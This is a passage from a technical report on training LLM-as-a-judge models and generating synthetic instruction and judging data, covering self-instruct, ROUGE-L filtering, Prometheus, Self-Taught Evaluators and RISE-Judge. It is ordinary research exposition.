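| Maths, general knowledge and human preferences | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Training on maths alone made the judge better at spotting correct answers but worse than the untrained model at predicting which answer people prefer. Adding general-knowledge questions reversed most of that decline, even though these questions also have right and wrong answers. Adding human preference data improved both scores.

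Each step may also have added examples, so some of the later gains could come from more data. But a shortage of data can't explain why the maths-only judge scored lower than the model it started from, so the narrow training seems to have done harm. The size of the loss is uncertain because Sun and colleagues tested at most 512 pairs from each part of a benchmark.

*Omni-Reward* (2025) found a similar pattern across media. Its reward models, which score answers for use in training other models, handle text, images and video. Training on one medium brought only marginal improvements, while training on a mixture generalised much better across tasks, though again the mixture may simply have meant more data. Xu and colleagues' 15-point gain on tool use after they added tool-use examples is consistent with this pattern, but it may also have come from having more data.

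### Is judging a general ability?

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* that strong models already have a general ability to judge, so a judge shouldn't need examples of every task. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 examples, keeping only GPT-4o judgments that were right with the two answers in either order. They then used DPO on another 20,000 examples, drawn from comparisons that GPT-4o had failed to judge reliably.

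The resulting judge, RISE-Judge, scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a common test of pairwise judging. A 70-billion-parameter judge trained on 680,000 examples got the same score, and a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on 900,000 got 85.2%. Yu and colleagues say they used about 2% to 40% of the data that other methods required, though the totals in their comparison give about 4% to 50%. Doubling the DPO data to 40,000 examples made no clear difference.

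Most of RISE-Judge's ability was there before any training as a judge. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same model without judge training, scored 87.0% overall and 96.6% on ordinary chat, the same chat score as RISE-Judge. The gains were in reasoning (87.5% to 98.8%), difficult chat comparisons (76.1% to 83.3%) and safety (87.7% to 91.9%).

RISE-Judge's dataset was small but not especially narrow. It included step-by-step maths, general chat, safety, and pairs designed to expose judges' biases. Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the judging prompts in different styles, with different criteria and in two languages. The judge's score barely changed across three different test prompts, so this rewriting probably helped it avoid the rigidity that Huang and colleagues had found. The work shows that a judge can need few examples per task, but not that it can be trained on few tasks.

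The gains also looked smaller on other tests. Sun and colleagues, whose two lead authors also led the RISE-Judge work, later found that its 7-billion-parameter version beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 9.1 points on RewardBench, but by only 2.4 on judging correctness and 3.3 on RMB, another benchmark. It scored 0.6 points lower than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human preferences. Yu and colleagues list open-ended questions and scoring single answers as weaknesses of RISE-Judge.

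Sun and colleagues give a more detailed version of the general-ability view. They found that models which solve more problems also judge better, and that all the models they tested reached about 95% accuracy when given the correct answer. Yet models often failed to apply their own knowledge when judging. One problem was to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x), given that (4, 7) lies on y = 3f(2x) + 1. Substituting gives f(8) = 2, so the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B worked this out correctly but then preferred a response whose answer was 4.

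Sun and colleagues trained a model to solve each problem before judging, with a reward for both steps. Across three benchmarks, the model misjudged 37.3% of the problems it could solve before this training and 21.1% after. The judge trained on only 20,000 pairs from three kinds of task and averaged 72.7% over four benchmarks, while a judge from the same model family trained on 72,700 pairs averaged 71.3%. This training seems to teach a model to apply knowledge it already has, which would explain why it needs little data. But the choice of tasks still mattered, because the judge did badly on human preferences when trained only on maths.

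*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) uses even less data, training base models to assess their own answers with just 160 prompts and rewards from GPT-5.4. The training improved both the answers and the accuracy of the self-assessments, and the gains held when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did the scoring. However, assessing one's own answers is a narrower task than judging other models.

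Laddha and colleagues' results, from models with no judge training, support the general-ability view. Qwen3-4B agreed with the answer key 87.81% of the time across eight benchmarks, less than two points behind the best 14-billion-parameter model. But the judges were given the reference answer, which removes much of the need for knowledge, so their success is little evidence of how well they would judge something without one, such as a condolence letter.

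There is also evidence that training affects a judge unevenly across subjects. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compares how often two trained 3-billion-parameter judges and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct give inconsistent verdicts. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had an inconsistency score of 0.530. M-Prometheus scored 0.245 and was more consistent in every category. JudgeLRM scored 0.515, but it was more consistent on maths and safety and less consistent on factual questions, so an average can hide a decline in some subjects. The two judges differ in both data and training method, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two, and a consistent judge can still be wrong.

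The general-ability view is probably right about tasks that have a checkable answer and that the base model can already do well. It is less convincing for preferences, specialist standards and unusual criteria, where being able to answer a question isn't enough to judge whether an answer is what the user wants.

### What experiment would settle it?

To isolate diversity, a study would have to change the number of task types and keep the amount of data fixed. Let A(N, k) be a judge's accuracy on task types absent from its training, after training on N examples spread evenly over k types. The effect of going from 2 types to 16 is then

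A(N, 16) − A(N, 2)

A controlled test could train two judges on 16,000 examples each, one with 8,000 examples of each of 2 types and the other with 1,000 examples of each of 16 types. Both would need the same base model, teacher, answering models, prompt format and number of distinct instructions. JudgeLM's scaling experiment varied the number of examples but not the mix of types. The comparison of 12 rubrics with 1,000 rubrics changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of variety.

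The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with different choices of the 2 types, since maths and code might transfer less well than chat and summarizing. They should also test the untrained model, to see whether narrow training makes the judge worse or just fails to help. They should report accuracy on the trained types too, because spreading a fixed number of examples over more tasks leaves fewer for each, so a judge that improves on unfamiliar tasks could get worse at the ones its owner cares about. None of this would be very expensive, given that Sun and colleagues trained a competitive judge on 20,000 pairs.

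None of the studies described here runs this experiment in full, though POLLUX, the Russian project, withheld whole task types from its judges' training. *WildReward* (2026) comes closest to the fixed-size part. It trains reward models on pairs of real-conversation datasets of the same size, one with ten times as many users as the other. The models trained on more users did better at every size tested. More users probably bring more kinds of task, but they also bring more writing styles and more varied opinions about what makes a good answer. The result therefore supports diversity in general but doesn't show that the variety of task types caused the improvement.

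## How does self-instruct turn a few written tasks into thousands?

Self-instruct works because a language model will continue a list in the style of its existing items. Wang, Kordi and colleagues used it to expand 175 seed tasks into 52,445 instructions for about $600.

### The procedure, step by step

Each round starts with a prompt whose first line is "Come up with a series of tasks", followed by eight numbered instructions. Six come from the human-written seeds and two from the model's own earlier output, which adds some variety. The prompt ends with "Task 9:", and GPT-3 continues the list until it stops by itself, reaches the length limit or gets to number 16. One prompt therefore yields at most seven new instructions. The prompt is probably written as an unfinished list because this was the original GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

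The model next turns each instruction into a complete example, with an input (if the task needs one) and an output. The method depends on whether the task is classification, meaning that the answer comes from a short, fixed set of labels. To find out, the procedure prompts GPT-3 with 31 of the seed instructions, 12 for classification tasks and 19 for other tasks, and asks which kind the new one is.

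For tasks that aren't classification, the model writes the input first and then the output. Given an instruction to sort a list, for example, it writes some numbers, then the same numbers sorted. For classification tasks, this order produced too many examples with the same label. When the task was to detect grammar errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, so the answer was usually "no error". Wang, Kordi and colleagues therefore had the model list the possible labels first for these tasks, then write an input to fit each one.

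The last step is filtering, which removes instructions that are too long or too short, that mention images or graphs (which GPT-3 couldn't handle), or that share too much wording with an instruction already in the pool. It also removes examples whose output only repeats the input. The remaining tasks are added to the pool and can serve as examples in later prompts.

```
pool = 175 human-written tasks
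repeat until the pool is large enough:
    examples = 6 human-written + 2 generated instructions, chosen at random
    new = up to 7 instructions that the model writes after the examples
    for each instruction t in new:
        if t is a classification task:
            list the labels, then write an input for each label
        else:
            write an input if t needs one, then write the output
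        if t passes the length and keyword checks
           and ROUGE-L(t, s) < 0.7 for every s in pool:
            add t, with its valid examples, to pool
```

### What the filter catches and misses

ROUGE-L is the measure of shared wording in that last test. Lin, in *ROUGE*, designed it for grading summaries. It depends on the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with or without other words in between. If the texts have m and n words and the subsequence has L, then

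recall = L/m, precision = L/n

and, giving the two equal weight,

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

The score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no word in common. It also depends on word order. In Lin's example, "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 against "police killed the gunman", while the same four words reordered as "the gunman kill police" score 0.5.

Suppose the pool contains "Write a short poem about autumn leaves" and the model proposes "Write a short story about autumn leaves". Both have seven words, and six of them match in order, so the score is 12/14, or about 0.86. That is above the 0.7 cutoff, so the filter rejects the new task.

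Suppose instead that the pool contains "Grade an essay on the causes of the First World War" and the model proposes "Mark a student's paper about why WWI began". The two instructions ask for almost the same thing, but they share no words, so the score is 0 and the filter keeps both.

So the filter detects shared wording but not shared meaning. It does the most harm to short instructions that differ in one important word. "Translate this sentence into Thai" scores 0.8 against "Translate this sentence into French", so if the pool already has the French task, the filter rejects the Thai one in that wording. Longer instructions get past the filter more easily. The generated instructions average about 16 words, and two instructions of that length pass if they share 11 words in order (0.69) but fail if they share 12 (0.75). A model can therefore reuse one template many times if it changes about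 a third of the words each time.

The filter also discards much of the generated text. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) report in *SeDi-Instruct* that self-instruct has to generate 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000. The share rejected grows with the pool, since each new instruction is compared with more existing ones. They raised the similarity threshold to 0.85, which cut the share rejected from about half to a fifth. To limit the effect of the extra near-duplicates, they grouped similar instructions and built each training batch from different groups. These changes, together with a method for replacing weak seeds during training, improved accuracy by 5.2% and cut the cost of generation by up to 36%. Some repetition seems tolerable if the training procedure spreads similar instructions across batches.

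### How good were the 52,445 instructions?

Wang, Kordi and colleagues checked a sample of 200 tasks generated by GPT-3. Nearly every instruction described a valid task, but only 54% of the examples were valid in every part, mainly because of wrong outputs.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data still raised its ROUGE-L score on unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on private user data and human annotations, scored 40.8.

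Wang, Kordi and colleagues trained GPT-3 on different amounts of the data and rated the results on their 252 user-oriented tasks. Performance improved little after 16,000 instructions, less than a third of the total. On Super-NaturalInstructions, it levelled off after a few hundred. Having a better model, text-davinci-003, rewrite the outputs for the same instructions raised performance by 10%, which helped more than adding similar instructions beyond 16,000.

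Later teams found similar limits with stronger generators. Sun, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*, translated the 175 seeds into Japanese and had GPT-4 expand them to 52,000 examples. Most of the improvement came with the first 5,000 examples.

The limit varies by task, though. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models*, Ji, Deng and colleagues (2023) expanded a Chinese version of the seeds with ChatGPT and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on between 200,000 and 2 million examples. Brainstorming was best at 200,000 examples. Maths and code stopped improving at 1 million, when performance was still poor, while extraction and classification were still improving at 2 million. An average over all tasks would have hidden these differences. The researchers suspect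 that ChatGPT's maths and code examples contained too many errors, or that the model was too small to learn from them. Either way, generating more examples of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

### How closely do the results follow the seeds?

The seeds keep their influence however large the pool becomes, because six of the eight examples in every prompt are human-written. Generating 52,445 instructions at seven per prompt required at least 7,500 prompts, so each seed appeared in more than 250 of them on average. Wang, Kordi and colleagues note that a coding task in the prompt makes new coding tasks more likely, and that a seed's worked answer shows the model how to write the code. The mix of tasks can drift somewhat, as classification tasks made up 14% of the seeds and 22% of the generated instructions.

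Seeds also reflect assumptions about who is asking. Before generating Chinese data, Ji and colleagues rewrote some of the seeds, which depended heavily on Western culture. Sun, Wan and colleagues had two native speakers correct seeds translated into Japanese. A model trained on the resulting data scored 5.71 out of 10, against 4.45 for the same model trained on a machine translation of Alpaca. The corrected seeds may not explain the difference, because GPT-4 wrote the new data and an older model wrote Alpaca.

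Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested the same 175 seeds on current models. They generated 1,000 instructions with each of several methods and measured diversity with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct kinds of instruction. The seeds scored 20.0. Without seeds, the models produced a narrower range of instructions, and each model tended towards different kinds. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0, GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower. Self-instruct-style expansion of the seeds scored close to the seeds. A method that drew on the whole seed set at once scored highest, at 29.1.

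So seeds still help, even with models far better than GPT-3, but the standard method mostly multiplies the variety already in them. The comparison with the seed set is slightly uneven, because a sample of 1,000 can hold more variety than one of 175. A score of 29.1 also doesn't show whether any of the 29 kinds were missing from the seeds.

The mix of domains in the seed tasks can persist through many rounds of generation. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) describes expanding 639 tasks for agents that work in a computer's command line. The pipeline ran for 15 rounds, each starting from the previous round's output, with limits to stop a few kinds of task from taking over. Data-processing tasks made up 1.3% of the seeds, and their descendants made up 2.2% of the last round. For build-and-compile tasks, the share fell from 23.3% to 17.0%. The limits evened out the mix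 a little, but descendants of the data-processing seeds were still rare. Each task was counted under the domain of its original seed, so the counts couldn't have shown a new domain if one had appeared.

Wang, Kordi and colleagues warned from the start that most of the gains would probably go to common tasks, because language models do best on what is common in their training text. They also expected the method to be brittle with "uncommon and creative instructions". They were concerned that repeated generation would amplify social biases, and saw the difficulty of getting balanced labels as a sign of the model's prior biases. The first warning matters most to someone trying to fill a gap in public datasets, because a missing task is often one that people seldom write down and that a model therefore seldom produces unprompted.

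### Is it enough to ask for variety?

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) suggests that simply telling the model to be more varied works badly. In one experiment, a model wrote 6,400 arithmetic problems in advance, with an explicit instruction to range from easy to hard. The problems were visibly less diverse than those from a system that adjusted its questions as a second model learned to solve them, and training on them worked less well. The paper's explanation is that models struggle to follow abstract requests such as "generate diverse" and do better with a concrete measure of difficulty.

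The kind of model that generates the tasks may also matter. Wang, Kordi and colleagues used a model without instruction training, whereas most people today would use a chat model. *EPSVec* (2026) compares film reviews from both kinds of model with real reviews. The instruction-tuned models began their reviews in far fewer ways than people did, and the results were polished but simplistic. Repeating self-instruct with a chat model could therefore produce cleaner but less varied tasks, though none of these studies tested that directly on instructions.

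### Making tasks harder

Evol-Instruct was an early attempt to rewrite simple instructions into more demanding ones. *Tag-Evol* (2025) gives the rewriting model a set of tags to work into the instruction, so a developer can control what the model adds and how much. Rewriting is more likely to deepen a task than to turn it into a different kind of task. *CircuitSynth* (2026) describes both ordinary prompting and Evol-Instruct as prone to "coverage collapse", meaning they overproduce patterns that are already common.

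*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) adds steps before the model writes a new instruction. For open-ended tasks, the model first reads two seeds, lists what they have in common and makes a plan. For maths and science, it also solves each new problem as it writes it. The table shows the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on four reasoning tests after training on the generated data.

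| Training data | Examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-instruct questions and answers | 5,000 | 42.7% |
| The same questions, with reasoned answers | 5,000 | 49.5% |
| Questions and answers both written after reasoning | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| The same, keeping only examples whose answer matched a majority vote | 2,926 | 57.2% |

Better answers accounted for 6.8 of the 10.3 points between the first and third rows, and better questions accounted for the other 3.5. A developer who needs only the instructions should expect a gain closer to 3.5 points. Filtering added another 4.2 points while removing two fifths of the data.

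On open-ended tasks, the planned instructions also beat ordinary self-instruct, averaging 53.9 on two chat benchmarks against 47.4, and real users' questions from WildChat, which scored 46.8. These results concern training assistants, and the method still depended on real users because its seeds were 4,000 good WildChat questions.

The researchers in that experiment always drew both seeds from the same category, because mixing storytelling with coding produced unnatural tasks. As a result, a category with no seeds gets no new tasks. They also found that keeping only the instructions with the best scores overall changed the mix of topics, since some topics score higher than others. A quality filter can therefore create gaps in coverage unintentionally. They avoided this by picking the best of 32 candidates from each prompt.

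In *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), an agent tests every question before accepting it. The agent reads a computer science paper and writes a question with a scoring rubric. A weak model and a strong model then each try to answer it. The agent accepts the question only if the strong model averages at least 0.65, the weak one scores below 0.5, and the gap is at least 20 points. Otherwise it tries a different angle. Each accepted question took 6.59 rounds on average, and 80% of failed rounds failed because the question was too easy.

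The two models scored almost the same without this loop, 0.677 and 0.696, but 0.458 and 0.772 with it. The weak model also learned more from the accepted questions. On the harder of two tests, it scored 0.632 after training on them and 0.500 after training on the same number of ordinary questions. The same model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the questions, supplied the training reward and graded the tests, so the weak model may have improved partly by learning to give answers that Kimi scores highly.

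When Kulikov and colleagues turned to legal documents, however, the ordinary questions were too hard. The weak model averaged only 0.159, so the agent made the questions easier. The method aims for questions that separate better answers from worse ones, which is a more useful target than difficulty alone. It also needs a lot of source material. More than 10,000 papers yielded 2,800 accepted questions, and a final check reduced them to 1,300.

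### Naming the missing tasks

A more direct way to fill a gap is to specify the kind of task wanted. With a topic tree, the developer or a model divides a field into topics and subtopics, then generates tasks for every branch, including uncommon ones. The tree in *ANDES* (2026) has 72 topics, 394 themes and 1,182 scenarios. *ANDES* can also focus generation on particular branches to improve one ability.

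A tree makes it easy to count how many of its branches a dataset covers, but not to spot topics missing from the tree. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model may leave something out each time it expands a branch, and the dataset then loses everything below the missing branch. If a tree of cats omits shorthairs, the tasks generated from it won't include them. The paper's system, Simula, uses several steps to recover missing branches, and a person can accept or reject the factors on which it builds the trees. Reviewing a few hundred headings is a good use of an expert's time, and much quicker than reading thousands of finished tasks.

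Trees also work poorly for tasks that belong in two places. *CircuitSynth* makes this criticism of TreeSynth, a 2025 method that keeps splitting the space of possible data and samples from the smallest parts. Summarizing a contract is both a legal task and a summarizing task, so a single tree has to put it under one heading or duplicate it. Simula builds a separate tree for each factor, which suits instructions better. With one tree for subject and another for form, a developer can ask for every sensible combination and see which ones have no tasks.

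*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called SAO in which a model adopts different personas and writes the prompts each might send. A beekeeper and a payroll clerk have different problems, so the model is likely to produce tasks that it wouldn't write without a persona. But it can only write what it imagines a beekeeper would ask, so personas are probably better for varying topics and tone than for discovering what people in a real profession find difficult.

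Some developers avoid the small seed set altogether. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns real users' queries into 4.3 million templates, such as a request to summarize some topic, and fills them from web documents to make about 1.08 billion instructions. The instructions are spread quite evenly across templates, with none accounting for more than 0.09% of the total, but the result still depends on where the queries came from. About half of the instructions come from templates based on GooAQ, a collection of search questions, and only 6% from templates based on WildChat.

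### Filtering by meaning

Many developers now compare embeddings instead of words, which should catch pairs like the two First World War tasks. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset of prompts for image generators, does this because filters based on word overlap can delete prompts that share a template but mean different things. It treats two prompts as duplicates if their cosine similarity, a measure of how close their embeddings are, exceeds 0.8. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling language models, reports that removing the most similar 10% to 20% of synthetic data did not harm the model's core abilities.

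Since embeddings tend to reflect topic, such a filter may still reject the story about autumn leaves. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) describes a sensible way to reduce this problem. The POLLUX project compares synthetic instructions only with others of the same task type, so a poem would be compared only with other poems. It compares them first by embedding and then by overlap in characters, and has a language model check for remaining duplicates. The procedure needs reliable labels for task type, but a developer trying to fill gaps between task types needs those anyway.

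Filters of either kind can only remove tasks. If a model never proposes a condolence letter, a better similarity measure won't add one.

### Having a model look for weak areas

*Language Models as Continuous Self-Evolving Data Engineers* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes LANCE, a method in which the model also reviews the seed data before writing anything. The model scores each seed example from 0 to 10 against principles such as clarity, usefulness and challenge. If the average is below 7, it writes new instructions on the same theme. If the example scores well, it writes a deliberately flawed answer for preference training. The model then trains on the results and repeats the process.

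LANCE raised Qwen2-7B's average score over six benchmarks by 3.64 points, compared with 0.06 for self-instruct. Almost all of the gain came from GSM8K, a school maths test, where the score rose from 60.96 to 82.11. The other five scores barely changed, so the result is only limited support for targeting weak areas. The review step may have contributed little, because LANCE also adds preference training, and SPIN, a rival method that uses preference-style training, gained 3.41 points.

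A more basic problem is that this kind of review can find bad examples of tasks in the dataset but cannot detect missing tasks, which have no examples to score. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) comes closer to what is needed by tagging every instruction, choosing informative ones as seeds, and generating more data where the trained model performs poorly. Testing the model can expose a weakness that reading the data would not, but only if the test includes the task.

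Kim, Kim and Lee record how many of the instructions generated from each seed survive the duplicate filter. They drop the seeds that mostly produce repeats, and promote generated instructions from batches that had a large effect on the model during training. This keeps the process productive, but it could remove a seed for an important, narrow task, because such a task may allow few variations.

### One model or several?

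Yu, Mou and colleagues found that different models tend to generate different tasks, so using several generators ought to widen the range. The available evidence is mostly about responses, however. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) kept the instructions from Dolly-15K and had either one model or four write the responses. Llama models fine-tuned on responses from four models kept a wider range of output, and predicted human text better, than those fine-tuned on responses from one. The human responses were more varied than any model's, scoring 89 on a lexical diversity scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 80 for the synthetic ones.

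Models tend to prefer their own writing when they act as judges. The same study found that fine-tuning reduced this bias most when the data came from people, less when it came from several models, and least when it came from one. But the single source was always a Llama model, like the models being trained. Some of the difference may come from training on a related model's output, and data from a single unrelated model might have reduced the bias more.

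Adding generators doesn't guarantee better data. *BeyondWeb* (2025) had four models from different families rewrite web text for pretraining, and models trained on the results scored between 48.9% and 49.9%. The choice of generator may matter less there because the web text already supplies the content, whereas in self-instruct the generator has to invent the task. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) reports gains from sending each prompt to the teacher that best suits the student, and notes that this is not always the strongest model. For writing instructions, mixing several models is an easy precaution, but it is no substitute for naming the missing tasks, because if every model rarely produces condolence letters, the combined data will still contain very few.

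## How is self-instruct adapted to produce training data for judges?

Self-instruct turns a small set of human-written tasks into thousands, each with a model's best attempt at an answer. Training data for a judge must also include mediocre and bad answers, with a verdict on how good each one is. It also needs grading criteria, and often reference answers for questions the judge couldn't answer alone. Above all, the verdicts must be right, because the judge will learn to reproduce them.

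Some developers collect answers from many models and have a teacher model grade them. *Eye of Judgement* describes this method for the POLLUX judges: 15 open models answered equal shares of the synthetic instructions, and DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers. These answers contain mistakes that models really make, but the teacher has to find them. Other developers choose the verdict first, such as 3 out of 5, and ask a model to write an answer that deserves it. This answer doesn't need grading, but the recorded verdict is wrong whenever the model writes a better or worse answer than requested.

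### The Feedback Collection starts from rubrics

Kim and colleagues chose the scores first when they built the Feedback Collection to train Prometheus. They also applied the idea of self-instruct to rubrics before applying it to tasks:

1. Each author wrote rubrics that seemed important for judging language models, 50 in total.
2. GPT-4 read four of the 50, picked at random, and wrote a new one. It then paraphrased the new rubric, so that a judge would meet similar criteria in different words. Ten rounds of this brought the total to 1,000.
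3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions, each with a reference answer that would earn a 5.
4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote one answer for every score from 1 to 5, with an explanation of the score.

That makes 1,000 × 20 × 5 = 100,000 records. When Kim and colleagues asked for all the parts at once, GPT-4 wrote similar answers regardless of the score. They got better results at lower cost by first requesting the instruction and reference answer together, then requesting each scored answer with its explanation.

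They also tried to keep judges from learning shortcuts. Every answer had to have as many sentences as the reference answer, so that a judge couldn't learn to reward length. Most answers came out near 200 tokens, whatever their score. Each score appears 20,000 times, so a judge gains nothing by favouring one.

The table follows one rubric through the steps. The rubric comes from an example that Kim and colleagues published to compare Prometheus with GPT-4. The score descriptions and reference answer were invented for this report to complete the example.

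| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Rubric | Could someone who isn't an expert understand the answer? |
| Score descriptions (invented) | 5: a newcomer could follow every sentence. 3: a newcomer would get the main idea but stumble over some terms. 1: only a specialist could follow it. |
| Instruction | Explain photosynthesis so that a middle school student could understand it. |
| Reference answer (invented) | Plants make their own food. They take in water and air, and use sunlight to turn them into sugar. |
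| Answer meant to score 3 | Calls photosynthesis a "biochemical reaction", gives chemical formulas, and mentions chlorophyll and chloroplasts, but ends with a plain summary |
| GPT-4's explanation | The terms and formulas could confuse a student, and a simple analogy or a step-by-step description would help. Score: 3. |

The score seems about right, but the record has two faults. GPT-4 was instructed not to mention the rubric in the task, yet this task practically states it, so a judge could reach the verdict without reading the rubric. The full explanation also praises the answer for using analogies, but it contains none, and a judge trained on such explanations may learn to praise answers for features they don't have.

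Because the rubric comes first, the dataset covers only tasks that suit the rubrics someone imagined. A rubric about whether a reply is formal enough for one's boss will lead to workplace emails. If no rubric covers whether a summary has missed an important clause, the dataset will probably include few contracts to summarize. GPT-4 was prompted to write criteria that people in different industries might find practical, but it had to guess what those people needed, and the examples it was given always came from the original 50.

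Kim and colleagues noticed that the resulting instructions tend to be long and detailed, such as a city planner's request for new ways to reduce traffic and pollution. Outside tests have shorter questions, such as a request to explain quantum mechanics, and the researchers suspect this difference partly explains why Prometheus did worse on those tests.

Prometheus checked the variety of its rubrics by measuring ROUGE-L between random pairs, and concluded from the low scores that the criteria were distinct. But ROUGE-L misses paraphrases, and GPT-4 was prompted to paraphrase rubrics. The 1,000 rubrics probably include these paraphrases, in which case there are fewer than 1,000 different criteria.

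### Turning scores into comparisons

For *Prometheus 2*, Kim and colleagues reused the Feedback Collection to make a pairwise dataset, the Preference Collection. Each of the 20,000 instructions has five answers, which form ten pairs, for a total of 200,000 comparisons. In each pair, the answer with the higher intended score is labeled the better one, and GPT-4 wrote a new explanation comparing the two. The Preference Collection has twice as many records as the Feedback Collection but no new instructions or criteria.

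Four of the ten pairs differ by only one point. If an answer GPT-4 wrote as a 3 is closer to a 4, neither it nor the real 4 is clearly better, but the dataset still labels one of them the winner. Five annotators checked 200 of the comparisons and found that 99.5% of the explanations agreed with the verdict and 98.5% suited the criterion. They preferred the new explanations to the two old ones joined together 88% of the time. They did not check whether the winning answer was better.

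Kim and colleagues trained one model on the scores and another on the comparisons, then averaged the two models' weights. With Mixtral as the base, the merged judge's scores correlated with GPT-4's at an average of 0.670 on three tests, compared with 0.595 for a single model trained on both datasets. Its pairwise accuracy averaged 79.2%, compared with 75.3% for the single model.

### Making a worse answer by changing the question

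In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) took instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, instead of inventing them. They had the Mixtral model sort the instructions into categories and kept the 20,582 it labelled as reasoning, expecting these to be challenging. The selected instructions deal more with logic and science than WildChat as a whole, and less with relationships and entertainment.

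Mixtral answered each instruction, then wrote a related but different instruction and a good answer to it. This second answer became the worse answer to the original instruction. For example, if the original asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, the altered instruction might ask about a cotton shirt, and its answer might sensibly recommend a hot wash. That answer is correct for the shirt but useless for the carpet. Because it is also well written, a judge has to notice that it answers a different question.

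Altering the instruction worked better than asking for a bad answer directly. The judge trained by Wang, Kulikov and colleagues scored 83.8 on RewardBench with altered instructions and 80.7 with deliberately bad answers.

"Self-Taught Evaluators" sampled 15 judgments with explanations for each pair of responses and kept one at random from those that picked the intended winner. If none did, the pair was discarded. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was fine-tuned on the kept judgments, and the new judge wrote the next round of training judgments. This process was repeated, with fine-tuning starting from the original model each time. The model's RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 83.9 after one round and 88.3 after five. A majority vote over 32 judgments raised it to 88.7, which the paper reports as the best result for a generative judge in 2024.

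The same base model scored 85.6 after one round of training on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human annotations, and peaked at 87.0 after further rounds. The synthetic pairs overtook the human labels only after repeated rounds. On MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human votes, the synthetic method gained much less, rising from 77.8% to 78.9%.

The RewardBench gains were largest outside reasoning, even though every training instruction was a reasoning task. The reasoning score rose only from 78.5 to 81.0, while difficult chat rose from 58.9 to 84.2 and safety from 69.2 to 91.5. Difficult chat probably improved because the training pairs mainly teach a judge to check whether an answer addresses the question. RewardBench's difficult chat section includes pairs from LLMBar, where many losing answers respond to a similar but different instruction, as in the training pairs. Part of the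 25-point gain may therefore come from training on the same kind of wrong answer.

The judge's scores still depended on which instructions were used for training. One round of training on WildChat's coding instructions gave an overall score of 79.4, compared with 83.5 for its reasoning instructions. The coding data also lowered the difficult chat score from 58.9 to 55.9.

Later judges have scored above 88.7, including RISE-Judge at 92.7. Developers have also changed how they train on the pairs. J1, a 2025 judge partly from the same team, learns from synthetic pairs by reinforcement learning, according to Zangooei and colleagues. It is rewarded for correct and consistent verdicts, so it doesn't have to imitate a stored explanation.

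### Adding explanations to old data

A developer who already has reliable verdicts can generate only the explanations. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets. For each example, a model wrote one critique arguing for the correct verdict and another arguing for a wrong one. In pairwise data, the wrong verdict favored the other answer. On a five-point scale, it was at least two points from the correct score. The judge was then trained with a variant of DPO to prefer the critique supporting the correct verdict.

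Some critiques argued for a different verdict from the one attached to them. This happened in 23.7% of the critiques for wrong verdicts and 0.8% of those for right ones, probably because it's hard to write a convincing case for a bad answer. The team used a prompted checker to remove the inconsistent critiques from the critiques for right verdicts. They also used a separate reward model to score the examples in four of the largest datasets, and dropped the lowest-scoring ones. To decide whether to include each dataset, they trained on it separately.

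The judge averaged 0.756 over three kinds of judging task, up from 0.660 for its base model. Its agreement with experts rose from 64% to 74% on medical conversations and from 66.4% to 71.7% on financial questions. But its accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.8% on a test of long answers to questions. Better explanations can help a judge learn more from existing tasks, but this method adds no new tasks.

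### Writing an answer that flips the verdict

The CPA method of October 2026 adds a second answer to each pointwise record that should get the opposite verdict from the first. Zangooei and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write these answers and DeepSeek-R1 to check them. When a pair failed the check, they tried again, up to a fixed limit.

Judging by the record counts, about 91% of items received an acceptable second answer. The share ranged from 85% for factual correctness to 99% for whether a text reads as AI-written. Adding the pairs helped most on hallucination, where macro-F1 rose from 94.9 to 99.6. On leaks of unsafe content, macro-F1 rose from 88.6 to 89.6, which is within the variation between runs.

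These results seem to conflict with *Prometheus 2*, because training on scores and pairs together beat merging two separately trained models by 90.4 to 86.6. Zangooei and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on where the pairs come from. Let θ_point and θ_pair be the best parameters for each kind of data alone, and let w be the pointwise share of the training examples. The matrices H_point and H_pair describe how sharply each kind of training error curves as the parameters change. Joint training then gives approximately

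θ_joint = [wH_point + (1 − w)H_pair]⁻¹ [wH_point θ_point + (1 − w)H_pair θ_pair]

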